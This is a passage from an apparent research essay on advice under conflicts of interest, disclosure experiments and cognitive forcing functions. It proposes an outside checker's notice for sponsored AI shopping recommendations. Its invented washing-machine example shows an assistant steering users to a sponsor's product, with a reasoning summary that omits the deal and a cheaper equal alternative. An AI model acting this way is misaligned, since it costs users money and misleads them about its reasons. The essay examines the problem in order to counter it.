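People with one biased adviser did worse when the conflict of interest was disclosed. For people who also had an unbiased adviser, disclosure reduced the average error by $1.22, even though the biased advice was again more exaggerated. They didn't have to estimate the size of the bias, because they knew from the disclosure whose advice to prefer. The error was also smaller when the unbiased advice came second ($2.75) than when it came first ($3.56).

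Robertson also put a conflict notice on unbiased advice, to imitate an adviser who has a conflict of interest but gives honest advice anyway. The average error was $4.77, almost the same as with no note but $1.21 worse than with a note that the adviser was paid for accuracy. So adding the warning did little harm, while the reassurance helped people use good advice.

The main drawback of a second opinion is having to get one. In this experiment, participants received it free and automatically, but they might not have sought it themselves. Participants with no adviser were the least accurate but the most confident (6.07 on a ten-point scale), while those with two advisers and full disclosure were the most accurate and the least confident (4.69).

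A second language model could give users another opinion automatically and cheaply. Running it without the sponsor's instructions would remove one source of bias, but not biases that both models learned in training. In the tests of job and loan applications, for example, models from several companies favored female applicants. No study appears to have tested whether people choose better when a second model's advice appears beside a sponsored recommendation.

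### Asking for the user's own answer first

People may be less inclined to accept an AI's answer if they have to think about the question themselves. Designs that prompt this thinking are called cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people had to decide before they saw its suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

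When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion and explanation straight away, and 48% of the time with the forcing functions. On these meals, people still did worse with forcing than with no AI, finding the right ingredient 27% of the time rather than 49%. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%).

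Unlike a collapsed reasoning summary, which hides the reasons but shows the answer, the click-to-see version hid the AI's suggestion itself. This gave people a chance to form their own view first.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a more demanding test with 400 people. The tasks were logic questions from the LSAT and estimates of how many beans were in a jar. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw one of three variations:

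- a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information";
- highlighting on words that the model had been less certain about;
- an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the answer.

The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. In the table's results for the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

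| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: rejected bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

The unstated answer helped people reject bad estimates, but they also followed far fewer good ones. To capture both effects, Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell the two apart. For the logic questions with ordinary advice and with the disclaimer, the ratios were:

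ordinary advice: 0.66 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.2

disclaimer: 0.71 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 1.6

This was the only significant improvement in the ratio on either task (p = 0.04), and one such result among several comparisons could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, but the researchers warn that users may learn to ignore a message that never changes. Leaving the answer unstated nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars.

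The study can't show how much answering first helped, because every group did it. But answering first isn't enough, since people with ordinary advice still switched to bad advice on 56% of the relevant logic questions. The AI also swayed participants in the hiring and headline experiments described earlier, even though they had given an initial judgment.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that forcing functions made automation bias worse in some studies. *AI Watchdog* also found no earlier test of forcing functions as a defence against manipulative design in longer AI conversations.

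People who ask for a hotel recommendation usually have no answer of their own to give before seeing the assistant's. The assistant could instead ask how much they would pay for particular features before it names a hotel. A traveller who has said a pool is worth £5 a night would then have a reason to object if the assistant used the pool to justify an extra £30. This approach is untested, and the questions would annoy people who just want a quick suggestion.

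### Disclosure that makes advisers avoid conflicts

All the designs so far leave the conflict of interest in place. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether disclosure would lead advisers to avoid such conflicts. Their first experiment used the dot-estimating game described earlier. Advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, and disclosure made their advice more biased. In two further experiments, advisers could choose to earn either $5 if the advisee's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

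| | Advisers who chose the conflict | Advisees with an accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no disclosure | 63% | 14% |
| First experiment, compulsory disclosure | 33% | 35% |
| Second experiment, no disclosure | 39% | 30% |
| Second experiment, compulsory disclosure | 16% | 51% |
| Second experiment, voluntary disclosure | 24% | 52% |

In the first experiment, the average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it. Disclosure also helped advisees decide whom to trust. They trusted advisers without a conflict more than advisers with one, but only when conflicts were disclosed.

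Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, perhaps because advisees learned when an adviser had declined to disclose. All 65 advisers who rejected the conflict of interest chose to say so, while nine of the 20 who accepted it kept quiet. Users may not notice, however, when a company leaves out a statement about sponsorship.

The company that operates an AI assistant would have to choose to remove the source of bias. It could refuse a sponsorship deal, or accept advertising but keep the deal out of the assistant's instructions. An ordinary reasoning summary puts little pressure on the company to do either, because the summary can leave out the sponsor. A compulsory, conspicuous notice would make the deal embarrassing, which could lead companies to remove bias instead of merely disclosing it.

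It's less clear that companies would respond as the advisers did. Most advisers who rejected the conflict in the first experiment gave an ethical reason, and they gave up only a few dollars. A company might give up a large part of its income. The experimenters also ensured that every disclosure was true, whereas an auditor would have to check a company's claim that no sponsor had influenced an answer. But Sah and Loewenstein note that restaurants in Los Angeles improved their hygiene after they had to display their grades, and that carmakers improved their designs after rollover ratings were published.

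Avoiding the conflict of interest could hurt users if the sponsor's money pays for the advice. Robertson raises this objection to banning conflicted advisers. The coin-jar experiment illustrates it, since people with biased advice did much better than people with none. A free assistant that loses its sponsors might start charging, and some people would then go without advice.

### A mock-up of a better notice

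Suppose someone asks an online shop's assistant for a washing machine for two people, with low running costs and a price under £500. The shop has a deal with a manufacturer called Halden, and the assistant recommends the Halden W7 at £479. All the names and figures here are invented. An ordinary reasoning summary might read:

> I looked for an efficient machine with enough capacity for two people. The Halden W7 has low energy use, a 7 kg drum and a two-year guarantee, so it meets the user's needs.

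Every statement is true, but the summary doesn't mention the deal or the alternatives. A separate checker, run by a consumer organisation, could put this notice above the same recommendation:

> This shop has a deal with Halden. We asked its assistant your question 20 times with its instructions about Halden and 20 times without them. It recommended the Halden W7 18 times with the instructions and 3 times without them. The other 17 times without them, it recommended the Corvo 700, which costs £80 less.

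| | Halden W7 | Corvo 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £479 | £399 |
| Capacity | 7 kg | 7 kg |
| Electricity per year | £38 | £38 |
| Guarantee | 2 years | 2 years |

The user no longer has to guess the size of the bias. The notice gives a specific alternative, and the table shows that paying the extra £80 brings no improvement in the listed features.

The checker borrows its method from the cue tests described earlier. The Halden's share of recommendations falls from 90% to 15% when the instructions are removed, and the standard error of that difference is:

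√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10

A fall of 75 percentage points is more than seven times this standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reaching that level of confidence takes 40 extra answers, although the checker could reuse the results for common questions. The checker would also need access to the shop's instructions, which the shop may refuse to share unless the law requires it.

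No study appears to have tested such a notice as a whole, and the evidence for its parts comes from quite different settings:

| Part of the notice | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from outside the shop | Notes about human advisers' conflicts | Whether an outside source matters when the adviser is an AI |
| It appears before the recommendation | The first coin jar | Whether the order affects a real purchase |
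| It says how often the deal changed the answer | A statement of human advisers' average bias, which didn't reduce the average error | Whether people understand and use the counts |
| It names an unsponsored alternative | A second, unbiased human adviser | Whether a product chosen by the same model works as well |
| It includes a comparison table | Tests on models without human users | Whether people read the table and choose better |

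The notice should also help people accept good recommendations. If the assistant chose the Halden 17 times out of 20 both with and without the instructions, the checker could report that the deal made no visible difference. A general warning would cast doubt on the Halden whether or not the deal had affected the recommendation. Robertson's results suggest that reassurance can help people use good advice, but the reassurance has to be true. The checker can test only the influences it can remove. If training had biased the model towards the Halden, both sets of answers would favour it, and the user would wrongly be told that the deal had made no difference.
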